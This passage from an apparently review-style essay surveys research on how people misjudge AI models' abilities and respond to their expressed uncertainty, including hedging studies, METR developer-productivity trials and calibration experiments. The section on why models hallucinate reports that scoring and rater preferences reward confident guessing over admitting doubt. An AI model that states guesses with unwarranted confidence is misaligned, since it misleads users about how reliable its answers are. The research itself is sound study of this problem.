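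A more capable model can be less useful to someone who generalizes badly about what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user with 100 questions of each type tries both models and concludes that the first can do arithmetic and the second can do all mathematics. The user therefore gives the first model only the arithmetic questions, and it gets all 100 right. The user gives the second model all 300 questions, and it gets the 100 on single-variable calculus wrong. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user is better off with the weaker model.

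To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers scored eight of them on how well people's estimates would match the models' results. A right answer scored the estimated chance of success, b, and a wrong answer scored α(1 − b), so a larger α makes mistakes count for more. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when confidence is above a threshold of α/(1 + α). With α at 1 (a 50% threshold), GPT-4 had the best score (0.569). With α at 99 (a 99% threshold), GPT-4 had the worst (0.379), and the much weaker Alpaca had the best (0.392).

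This reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds. The scores at the 99% level differ by only 0.013, and they rest on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on BERT's predictions of what people would believe. The researchers also divided each score by the highest score possible for that model, so at the 99% level the result mainly measures how much people would doubt the wrong answers and gives a model almost no credit for making fewer mistakes. All eight models did badly on this measure, because the predicted estimates gave even wrong answers about a 60% chance of being right. On a second measure, GPT-4 was still the best at the 95% level and came last only at 99%.

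All eight models are now several generations old, so their ranking does not apply to current ones. The findings about how people generalize may hold for longer, although people's expectations have also had time to change. The survey also included a small comparison with human answers to chemistry and logic questions. When participants were more confident that another person would answer correctly, that person usually did better. The link between confidence and success was less clear for language models. Only 15 people supplied the human answers, so this is weak evidence that people predict each other better than they predict models.

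### Projecting human difficulty

One survey participant explained a judgment by writing that the model "had a problem with an easy question". The participant was assuming that a question easy for people should be easy for a model. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this assumption human projection and argue that it distorts what people learn from a model's results.

The assumption works well for people. Suppose a student is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Strong students solve 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak students solve 70% and 15%. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the student is strong after a single result:

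| Result | Chance that the student is strong |
|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 14% |
| Fails a hard problem | 32% |
| Solves an easy problem | 58% |
| Solves a hard problem | 80% |

If a model does better on tasks that people find easier, failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, and succeeding at a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than succeeding at an easy one. Neither is true if the model's chance of success doesn't depend on how hard people find the task. Dreyfuss and Raux found such a case when they gave 414 school mathematics questions to the 2023 version of ChatGPT. It got 82% right and failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty.

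They then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 people to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Both groups expected fewer correct answers on questions that humans find harder, but expectations fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT (a slope of −0.32) as for a person (−0.65). The slope for ChatGPT's actual performance was close to zero. After seeing one result, people who predicted ChatGPT also lowered their expectations more if it had failed an easy question than a hard one, and raised them more if it had answered a hard question correctly than an easy one.

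The same habit affected which tasks people delegated. In another experiment, participants assigned 60 mathematics questions to either a person or ChatGPT and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The questions were of two kinds, marked blue and green. People solved 78% of the blue ones and 23% of the green ones, while ChatGPT solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use ChatGPT only for green questions. At the end, participants chose a policy for ten more questions of each colour.

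When participants saw ChatGPT's name and its answers appeared as if typed, 55% chose the best policy and 34% used ChatGPT for everything. When the experimenters presented it as a neutral "black box", the figures were 73% and 15%. Dreyfuss and Raux explain the overuse as a belief in general ability, where people assume that if ChatGPT beats them at hard questions, it must beat them at easy ones too. In their theoretical model, someone who fully believes this never settles on using ChatGPT for just one kind of question. Most participants did, so the theory describes only a tendency. Participants also had little reason to look for a better policy, because using ChatGPT for everything would give an average of 13.2 right answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best policy.

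Projection can also lead to too little reliance. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some failures by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were useless, but some were closer to the question than others. For example, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might explain where to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Parents who saw the stranger failures lost more trust in Dewey, and 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Dewey answers most questions well, so many of these parents turned down a useful tool. Odd mistakes may still be a reason for caution in general, since a system that can confuse car seats with baby food is hard to predict. But a parent would spot that mistake immediately, while a plausible wrong answer could do more harm.

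Similar effects appear outside language models. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) cites a 2006 finding that people underestimate detection systems that miss things a human would easily see. In Müller's own experiments, participants rated a simulated system that highlighted people near railway tracks. Where those people stood relative to the tracks influenced the ratings most, so participants were partly judging the system on how well it assessed danger, which the instructions said it could not do.

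### Expecting one general ability

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people think of an AI's skill as one ability or several. In January 2023, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set they estimated their own score and that of a partner, which was either another person or a language model. Two thirds of the participants then learned the true scores. The researchers chose models that matched the human partners' accuracy on each topic.

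Participants without feedback expected an AI partner to score 3 points more than they did themselves, and a human partner 0.8 points more. Those with feedback adjusted their expectations quickly over the first four to six sets, then slowly. By the end, they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points above equally accurate human partners.

Kelly and colleagues analysed the estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing that explains a score by comparing a person's ability with the difficulty of the questions. The analysis fitted the estimates better when it allowed a separate ability for each topic, so people did notice strengths and weaknesses. But they expected an AI's abilities to be much more closely correlated than a person's, although the true correlations were similar. After the first round with the less accurate AI partners, participants lowered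 their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates were already too low. In Lee and See's terms, feedback improved the calibration of their trust much faster than its resolution.

Participants also misjudged themselves. The less accurate partners scored about 3 points below the average participant, yet after 16 sets participants still predicted similar scores for themselves and these partners. A decision to delegate depends on estimates of both the AI's ability and one's own, so a person who knows exactly how good the AI is can still delegate the wrong tasks.

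This evidence comes from early language models and only one kind of task. Each topic came up only four times, and four noisy scores are not much evidence of a weak spot, so some of the caution was reasonable. But the small sample does not explain why people were more cautious about judging an AI's abilities separately than a person's.

### When odd failures don't matter

The projection hypothesis predicts that people will be less willing to use a tool that fails at easy tasks than one that fails at hard tasks. Anthis and colleagues preregistered this prediction and tested it in their diagram experiment. The ten diagrams in the demonstration ranged from three boxes in a line to seven boxes with a more complex connection, such as a fork. The tool made errors on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones.

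People bid less to use the tool when they had seen more errors, but bids did not differ significantly between easy errors ($0.23 on average) and hard ones ($0.25). The experiment was not precise enough to rule out that easy errors lowered bids by about 3 cents more than hard ones, which is roughly the effect of two additional errors.

The average bid also doesn't show what participants learned. They bid on eight new diagrams, of which two were easy, two were hard and four were in between. Someone who had learned that the tool fails at simple diagrams should have bid less for the easy ones and more for the hard ones, and the two changes would roughly cancel out. Someone who had learned the opposite pattern should have ended up with a similar average. The averages would therefore be equal whether participants had learned the patterns perfectly or had noticed only the number of errors.

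Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing a jagged frontier's alignment, which is how well it matches what the user expected, from its clarity, which is how certain the user is about where it runs. Alignment makes clarity easier to reach because a few examples are enough to confirm what the user already thought. A strange frontier can also be clear. For example, people know that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. In the diagram experiment, errors at either end of the scale were about equally easy to notice, so the tool may have seemed equally predictable in both cases.

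This distinction reconciles some of the findings. The people who predicted ChatGPT's performance in mathematics saw one result before revising their estimates, and the parents saw a few failures with no visible pattern. With such unclear evidence, both groups had to rely on what they knew about humans. The diagram participants, by contrast, watched ten attempts in order of difficulty and then saw a summary.

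It fits the other experiments less well. Kelly and colleagues' participants knew the topic of every set and saw the scores, yet they still expected too little variation between topics. In the delegation experiment, colours marked the two kinds of question, and a third of participants still overused the human-like ChatGPT. Changing how ChatGPT looked changed their decisions, even though the pattern of its failures was equally visible. People seem to sometimes keep expecting an AI to have one general ability despite clear evidence that it doesn't.

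Another possible explanation is that beliefs and bids respond differently. Participants in the diagram experiment who saw easy errors did lower their questionnaire ratings of AI's usefulness more than those who saw hard errors. In an exploratory analysis, Anthis and colleagues also found that people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. This suggests that projection is strongest in people with little idea of what to expect. The experiment did not vary clarity, so the distinction remains a hypothesis. The researchers propose testing it with errors that are harder to trace, such as failures caused by unusual characters in a label.

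### Predicting choices

Many tasks for agents have no single right answer. An agent that invests money or makes a donation has to choose as its user would, so the user needs to predict its choices. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make economic decisions about matters such as risk and sharing money, and then to predict what GPT-4o, a model from 2024, would choose on behalf of a human user.

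In every problem, the average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's choice. Participants also projected their own preferences onto the model; cautious participants, for instance, tended to expect it to be cautious. This second error may well persist with later models, because people with different preferences cannot all be right in expecting the same model to share them. Participants projected their preferences onto other people about as much, but predicted other people's choices considerably more accurately.

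He and colleagues use a theoretical model to show how this misjudgment could leave users worse off when an AI improves. Suppose a user with average preferences notices only half of the gap between the AI's choices and their own, and the loss from delegating grows with the square of that gap. The user then sees a quarter of the true loss. Suppose also that deciding without the AI means a loss of 4 units in effort and error. If the true loss from delegating is 20, it looks like 5, so the user decides without the AI. If a better AI reduces the true loss to 12, it looks like 3, so the user delegates and loses 12 instead of 4.

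Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion about effort. In their model, a worker divides limited time between projects and spends less on each one as the AI gets better. A worker who overestimates the AI cuts back too far, and over some range a more capable AI lowers the pair's output. A worker who underestimates it still gains from each improvement, but more slowly. Both results are mathematical possibilities, and neither paper measures how often they occur in practice.

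### Does experience help?

He and colleagues found no evidence that participants with more experience of generative AI were better at predicting GPT-4o's choices. But general experience may be too broad to help, so a stronger test is to study people who use AI for work they know well.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran such a test for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen software developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers didn't have to use it. When they did, they most often used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

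| | Estimated effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

At the end, the developers believed they had saved 20% of their time, yet the working times they had reported themselves showed a slowdown. The confidence interval for the slowdown was wide, from 2% to 39%, but even its lower end is far from a 20% saving.

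The slowdown is out of date. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a larger experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. Those ten took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Neither result was statistically significant, and METR thinks both probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once, which made their working time hard to measure. METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

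That leaves no good benchmark for judging whether developers now estimate the benefit correctly. Their estimates have become much larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

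Developers who misjudge how much time AI saves on average may still be able to tell which tasks it will help with more. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, split the newer data by how much time developers had expected AI to save on each task. AI saved about 12% of the time on tasks where they had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Their forecasts may therefore be somewhat informative, but TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it gave a larger difference, and did not calculate the uncertainty.

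### When feedback teaches

The developers had years of expertise and months of practice with AI, but their work gave them poor feedback on speed. They did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Each developer completed about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI, and the tasks varied a lot in length. Even all 246 tasks together gave only a rough estimate of the effect, so no developer could have found it reliably from their own tasks.

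The accounts clerk is in a better position. Each invoice has a right answer, the same two kinds keep coming back, and a check takes five minutes. Checking ten foreign invoices gives the clerk an 89% chance of finding at least one error, compared with 10% for ten domestic invoices. A few dozen checks would usually be enough to show that foreign invoices have more errors, although proving a failure rate below 1% takes hundreds. But the clerk has to sort the results by kind, or they will show only the average error rate.

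Delayed feedback makes it harder to learn where a model will succeed. If errors are found only at the end of the quarter, the clerk may have forgotten which invoices seemed doubtful, and the model may have changed. An agent that spends a day on each task also gives people far fewer results to learn from than an assistant that answers a hundred questions in that time.

People's decisions about when to rely on an assistant also limit what they learn about it. A clerk who accepts every domestic invoice unchecked will not notice if the assistant starts to get them wrong, and one who never hands over foreign invoices will not notice if it improves on those. Qi and Wang cite a 2026 model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine can fail to learn whether it is better than they are, because they check selectively and experiment too little. Clerks could avoid this by occasionally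 checking a domestic invoice and handing over a foreign one.

The colour-coded delegation experiment gave participants immediate results, many repetitions and a visible distinction between tasks, but 27% of those with the neutral "black box" and 45% of those with the human-like ChatGPT still missed the best policy. Knowing measured averages may help people when personal experience doesn't. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of AI's value of any group in its survey, and METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it. They may also have overcorrected, or their work may benefit less from AI.

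## Does it help when a model says how sure it is?

People learn only slowly from experience where a model fails, so it would help if the model marked its own doubtful answers. Expressed uncertainty is any signal of doubt that a system shows its user, in words, numbers or highlighting. It can improve reliance only if three links hold:

- The model has an internal signal that tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.
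- The words, numbers or highlighting convey that signal.
- The reader acts on it by checking the doubtful answers and accepting the others.

In the accounts clerk's example, the assistant's "I'm not sure" saves much time only if it appears on the right invoices and the clerk acts on it. Counting both checks and missed errors, checking everything takes 5 minutes per invoice. If the phrase appeared on every foreign invoice and no domestic one, the clerk could check only the marked invoices, and the average would fall to 3 minutes. If it appeared on 80% of foreign invoices and 20% of domestic ones, the average would fall only to 4.9 minutes. The result would be the same if the marks were perfect but the clerk checked only three quarters of the marked invoices. If the phrase appeared at random, the clerk would do better to ignore it and check everything.

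### Internal confidence and readers' guesses

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and researchers can use these probabilities to measure its confidence in an answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But users of an ordinary assistant see only the text, not these probabilities.

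Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of a model's internal confidence its answers convey to readers. Their 301 participants read a model's answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's internal confidence as the probability of the letter it chose, relative to the other letters. For short-answer trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

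In the first experiment, 122 participants saw explanations in each model's default style. The table compares how well the models' confidence and the participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| Model | Internal confidence | Participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

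Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found that participants' estimates were further from the true success rates than the models' internal confidence was, which they call the calibration gap. Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Their estimates for GPT-3.5 had a calibration error of about 0.29, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

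The choice of questions probably made the overestimate larger. The researchers picked questions from across the range of the models' internal confidence, including many low-confidence ones, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who expected the models' usual accuracy would have guessed too high. But that doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling which answers were right.

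In the second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations that the researchers had altered. Each began with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and was long, short or just that statement. Participants' estimates followed the stated confidence closely. Longer explanations also raised their estimates, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the statement alone.

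Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence. They had varied the wording regardless of confidence, so they kept only the estimates for which the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. The calibration gap and the discrimination gap both narrowed for all three models, which showed that people could use a model's internal confidence when the wording conveyed it.

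However, this did not make people's own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Most participants did not know the subjects well enough to improve on a doubtful answer, and a warning can make answers more accurate only if the reader has a better source.

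All three models are old, and current models make fewer mistakes, so the gaps may be larger or smaller today. The internal signal may not have improved as much as accuracy. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests of agents, for example, discrimination improved on only one of the two benchmarks.

### Why the words don't match the signal

Training and testing rarely reward models for expressing doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a model to a student who guesses in an exam. If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that is only 10% confident still gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, so it scores best by never admitting that it doesn't know. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise its average score only when it was more than 75% confident. Kalai and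 colleagues want developers to penalize wrong answers in the leading benchmarks, because they think that adding separate tests for false statements would not be enough.

Partial credit doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites WildBench, which grades answers to real users' requests on a 10-point scale. Its guidelines suggest a lower grade for "I don't know" than for a fair answer with minor false statements.

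Benchmark scoring can explain why models guess when they should decline to answer. It explains less well why they leave out hedges such as "probably", because a test that grades only the answer would give "Canberra" and "probably Canberra" the same mark. Human preferences are a more likely cause. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes evidence that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

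Steyvers and colleagues suggest another possible cause. A model usually writes its answer before the explanation, and the text most likely to follow an answer is text that supports it. A model could therefore give an answer with 40% confidence and then write an explanation that shows no sign of doubt. Their experiments did not test this idea or the one about human preferences.

A model's hedges need stable meanings, so training it to hedge more often would not be enough. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this stability with 13 models and 11 datasets. To measure a model's confidence in a statement, they had it answer the same question several more times and calculated the share of answers that did not contradict the statement. They averaged this confidence over the sentences in which the model used a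 given hedge. If sentences with "probably" averaged 80%, they took "probably" to mean 80% for that model on that dataset.

A model could use hedges differently from people and still be informative if it used them consistently. Liu and Cohan found that models were fairly consistent within a dataset but less so across datasets. On new questions from the same dataset, the average confidence associated with a hedge differed from the model's confidence by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. On other datasets, the difference was 12 to 29 points. For GPT-5, it grew from 11 points to 26, so a user who had learned what the model's "probably" meant on one kind of question could badly misjudge it on another.

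Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from sentences without a hedge, which Liu and Cohan counted as a separate category. When they excluded these sentences, the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Whether a model hedges at all may therefore be informative, but its choice between "likely" and "possibly" is much less so. Even a stable hedge would not guarantee accuracy, because this measure counts a model as confident if it gives the same wrong answer every time.

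Part of the problem is turning numbers into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, isolated this step by giving nine models simulated forecasts of events such as floods, each consisting of 100 probabilities. The models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. A model lost points when its choices contradicted each other, for instance if it called one event "likely" and a more probable one "unlikely".

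When the models saw the same forecast again, they usually chose the same phrase. But their phrases did not follow the order of the numbers well, especially for certainty. The researchers then told the models the main probability and the strength of the evidence instead of having them work these out. This made the choices depend less on the topic but did not fix the ordering.

The test's design may partly explain the poor result for certainty. All the simulated forecasts were fairly precise, with standard deviations between less than 2 and about 7 percentage points for an event with a probability near one half. A model could reasonably describe all of them as fairly certain, but the scoring penalized models that did not use the full range of phrases. Six of the nine models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the overall result may understate how well large models do.

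### How readers respond to hedges

English speakers respond strongly to hedges. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it. Nobody relied on "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Phrases with almost the same meaning could have quite different effects. "I'm pretty sure it's" had a reliance rate of 52%, and "I'm pretty confident it's" had 84%. (All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so some of the differences could be chance.)

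This was a simulated trivia game without real model answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, used real ones. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and presented as the output of an invented AI search engine. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on four and wrong on four. Participants could also use any other source.

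One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. For two other groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The last group did not see the AI's answers.

| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
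| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The group that saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI significantly less often than the group that saw no hedges, and gave significantly more right answers. The differences for impersonal hedges were smaller and not significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording matters, but the evidence that first-person wording works better is weak, because they found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy when they compared the two kinds of hedge directly.

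Within the group that saw impersonal hedges, however, agreement fell from 84.7% for unhedged answers to 70.9% for hedged ones. In the first-person group, it fell only from 79.5% to 73.4%, a difference that was not significant. The first-person group did better partly because its members were more cautious about the AI's unhedged answers. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, they still gave the right answer 44% of the time, compared with 33% in each of the other two groups with AI. First-person hedges may have lowered trust in the whole system as well as in the hedged answers. Participants who saw them were also less willing to use the system in future.

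The group without AI did best, mainly because the AI was wrong so often. Participants without AI reported using an internet search for about 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the group that saw the AI's answers without hedges. Hedges restored some of this searching. First-person hedges raised it from 23% to 34% of answers.

The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted three models to answer multiple-choice questions and include a phrase expressing confidence or doubt. When GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three, used a strong phrase such as "I'm 100% sure", it was wrong 11% of the time in English, about 15% in Japanese and 18% in Mandarin. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was wrong almost half the time when it used such phrases, across the languages.

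The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. When the reply opened with a phrase expressing strong confidence, people relied on the AI an average of 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

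GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases were weak ones such as "I think". The extra hedging may not make its answers safer, because the same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues treat this as a danger. They multiply the rate of reliance on strong phrases by the rate at which those phrases introduce a wrong answer, which gives GPT-4o a risk of 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. This figure leaves out how often a model uses strong phrases, so it does not measure the risk of relying on an average answer.

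Discounting a Japanese hedge can also be sensible. GPT-4o answered about 77% of the Japanese questions correctly in a separate test. If its accuracy was similar when it added phrases about its confidence, at least 60% of its hedged answers must have been right, even if it hedged every wrong answer. Someone who treated each Japanese "I think" as a warning would check many correct answers. The difficulty for developers is that directly translating an English hedge can change how much people check.

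### Showing doubt in parts of an answer

A single hedge doesn't show which part of a long answer is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them right and half wrong. The page included links and a search panel for checking. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw one of three displays:

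- The whole-answer display was a bar with one uncertainty figure, which the model had stated itself.
- The step-level display was a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty figure.
- The word-level display coloured words red when the model had given them a low probability, with darker shades for more doubtful words.

| Display | Same answer as the AI | Right answer |
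|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

The word-level display made people agree with the AI more often, the opposite of what a warning should do. Accuracy did not differ significantly. People who saw the whole-answer or step-level display became less confident in their own answers but agreed with the AI no less often.

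The step-level display reduced outside checking. Participants clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. The paper also reports a click rate below 21% for the step-level group in another analysis, so the size of the drop is uncertain. One participant did not check because the AI seemed to "summarize all key information". Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display let people judge reliability without leaving the page. Accuracy did not fall noticeably, so the skipped checks may have done little to improve it. People did not finish noticeably faster, so there is no sign that the display saved them effort.

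The three displays differed in appearance as well as level of detail, and the word-level figures came from the model's probabilities while the others came from its own statements. A word's probability is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. A model might split its probability between "however" and "but" when the claim that follows would be the same, or give a high probability to every word of a common misconception. Colouring words may therefore draw attention to uncertainty that doesn't matter and make the rest of the text look reliable.

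Pointing to specific possible errors seems to work better than labeling each sentence with a confidence level, at least for deciding what to check. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 18 people looked for mistakes in long AI-written texts, with only five checks per text. When each sentence had a low, medium or high confidence label, participants used an average of 1.75 of the five checks on passages without an error. They used only 0.13 with U-Lens, a tool that lists the most doubtful details and explains what might be wrong with each. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. They judged 72.5% of the checked passages correctly with U-Lens, compared with 62.5% with the labels, but with so few participants this improvement could be chance.

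The list also made people less likely to check anything not on it. One participant said there was "no way" they would check a sentence that U-Lens had not marked. If the tool misses an error, users may be less likely to find it than if they had read the text without help.

### Accepting less or choosing better

Developers often hope that showing a model's uncertainty will calibrate people's reliance on it. If it does, the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones should widen. A drop in accepted wrong answers is not enough evidence by itself, because people may be accepting fewer answers overall.

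*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) makes it possible to separate the two. In this experiment, 400 people answered questions from a law-school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right half the time, and then answered again. For some participants, red and pink highlighting marked the words to which the model had given a low probability. Others saw the same one-sentence reminder to verify the advice each time. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer, scaled to 100 pieces of right advice and 100 of wrong advice.

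| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66 | 34 | 56 | 44 |
| Highlighting | 52 | 48 | 38 | 62 |
| Reminder to verify | 71 | 29 | 44 | 56 |

With highlighting, people accepted 18 fewer pieces of wrong advice but also 14 fewer pieces of right advice. The gap between the amounts of right and wrong advice they accepted grew only from 10 to 14, and the measure of appropriate reliance did not improve significantly. Most of the change was a general drop in acceptance. Highlighting also made people's confidence in their own answers a less useful guide, because their confidence rose more after bad decisions about the advice than after good ones.

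The reminder did better, widening the gap to 27. This is surprising because the same sentence appeared under right and wrong advice, so it couldn't help people tell them apart. It may have prompted people to think harder, or the result may have been luck, since this was the only significant improvement among 12 comparisons of the same kind. In the experiment's other task, estimating quantities from pictures, the reminder had no significant effect on appropriate reliance. Highlighting made people less willing to adopt an estimate completely, and the drop was larger for good estimates (from 47% to 30%) than for bad ones (from 32% to 23%).

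*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) interprets this experiment as evidence that warnings change people's awareness more easily than their behaviour, and that adding friction can change how much people rely on advice without helping them tell good advice from bad.

The same test explains the odd result for the word-level display in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment. That display raised acceptance of right answers from 83% to 89% and of wrong answers from 52% to 57%, so people accepted more of both but were no more selective. With the whole-answer display, they accepted 77% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, a narrower gap than with no display, although the difference could be due to chance.

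Kim and colleagues' experiment seems to contradict this, because hedges improved accuracy even though the researchers had placed them at random. A random hedge can't show people which answers are wrong, but it can prompt them to search, and searching can help them tell right answers from wrong ones. It also helped that the AI was right only half the time, so there were many errors to find.

With a more accurate AI, the same hedges could do harm. A first-person hedge lowered participants' accuracy by 3 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If these effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, random first-person hedges would help only when the AI was right on less than 74% of questions. Impersonal hedges lowered accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 points when it was wrong, so under the same assumption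 their limit would be 57%. These estimates are rough, but as models improve, hedges that don't track errors waste more of people's effort and help them catch fewer mistakes.

The simulation by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that hedges are more likely to help when they track the model's errors. Those hedges improved people's estimates of whether the model was right, but not their answers, because they had no way to check. Kim's participants could check, but the hedges they saw were uninformative. A better test of whether expressed uncertainty can improve reliance would combine informative hedges with a practical way to check.

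## What does an available AI answer do to the user's own judgement?

A model's expressed uncertainty helps people judge the model, but to decide whether to rely on it, they also need to judge their own ability. Suppose the accounts clerk gets 90% of foreign invoices right when working alone, and the assistant gets 80% right. The clerk should do those invoices without the assistant. But if seeing an answer on the screen makes the clerk feel more certain, or stops the clerk from thinking about what they would have answered, the clerk may misjudge how the two compare.

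The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with a diagnostic tool that performed better than two thirds of radiologists. Giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their average performance, because they didn't know when to defer to the tool and when to rely on themselves. They often overrode even its confident predictions. When a language model answers in fluent prose, it seems easier to make the opposite mistake and trust the answer too much.

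### Saying "I don't know"

People who know the limits of their knowledge sometimes decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments, with 3,132 participants, that tested whether access to AI changes this. Each participant answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline any of them. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, so the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always gave a wrong answer.

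In experiment 1a (314 people), one group could ask the model each question and the other had no AI. People declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so experiment 1b (310 people) used stored wrong answers instead. In that experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

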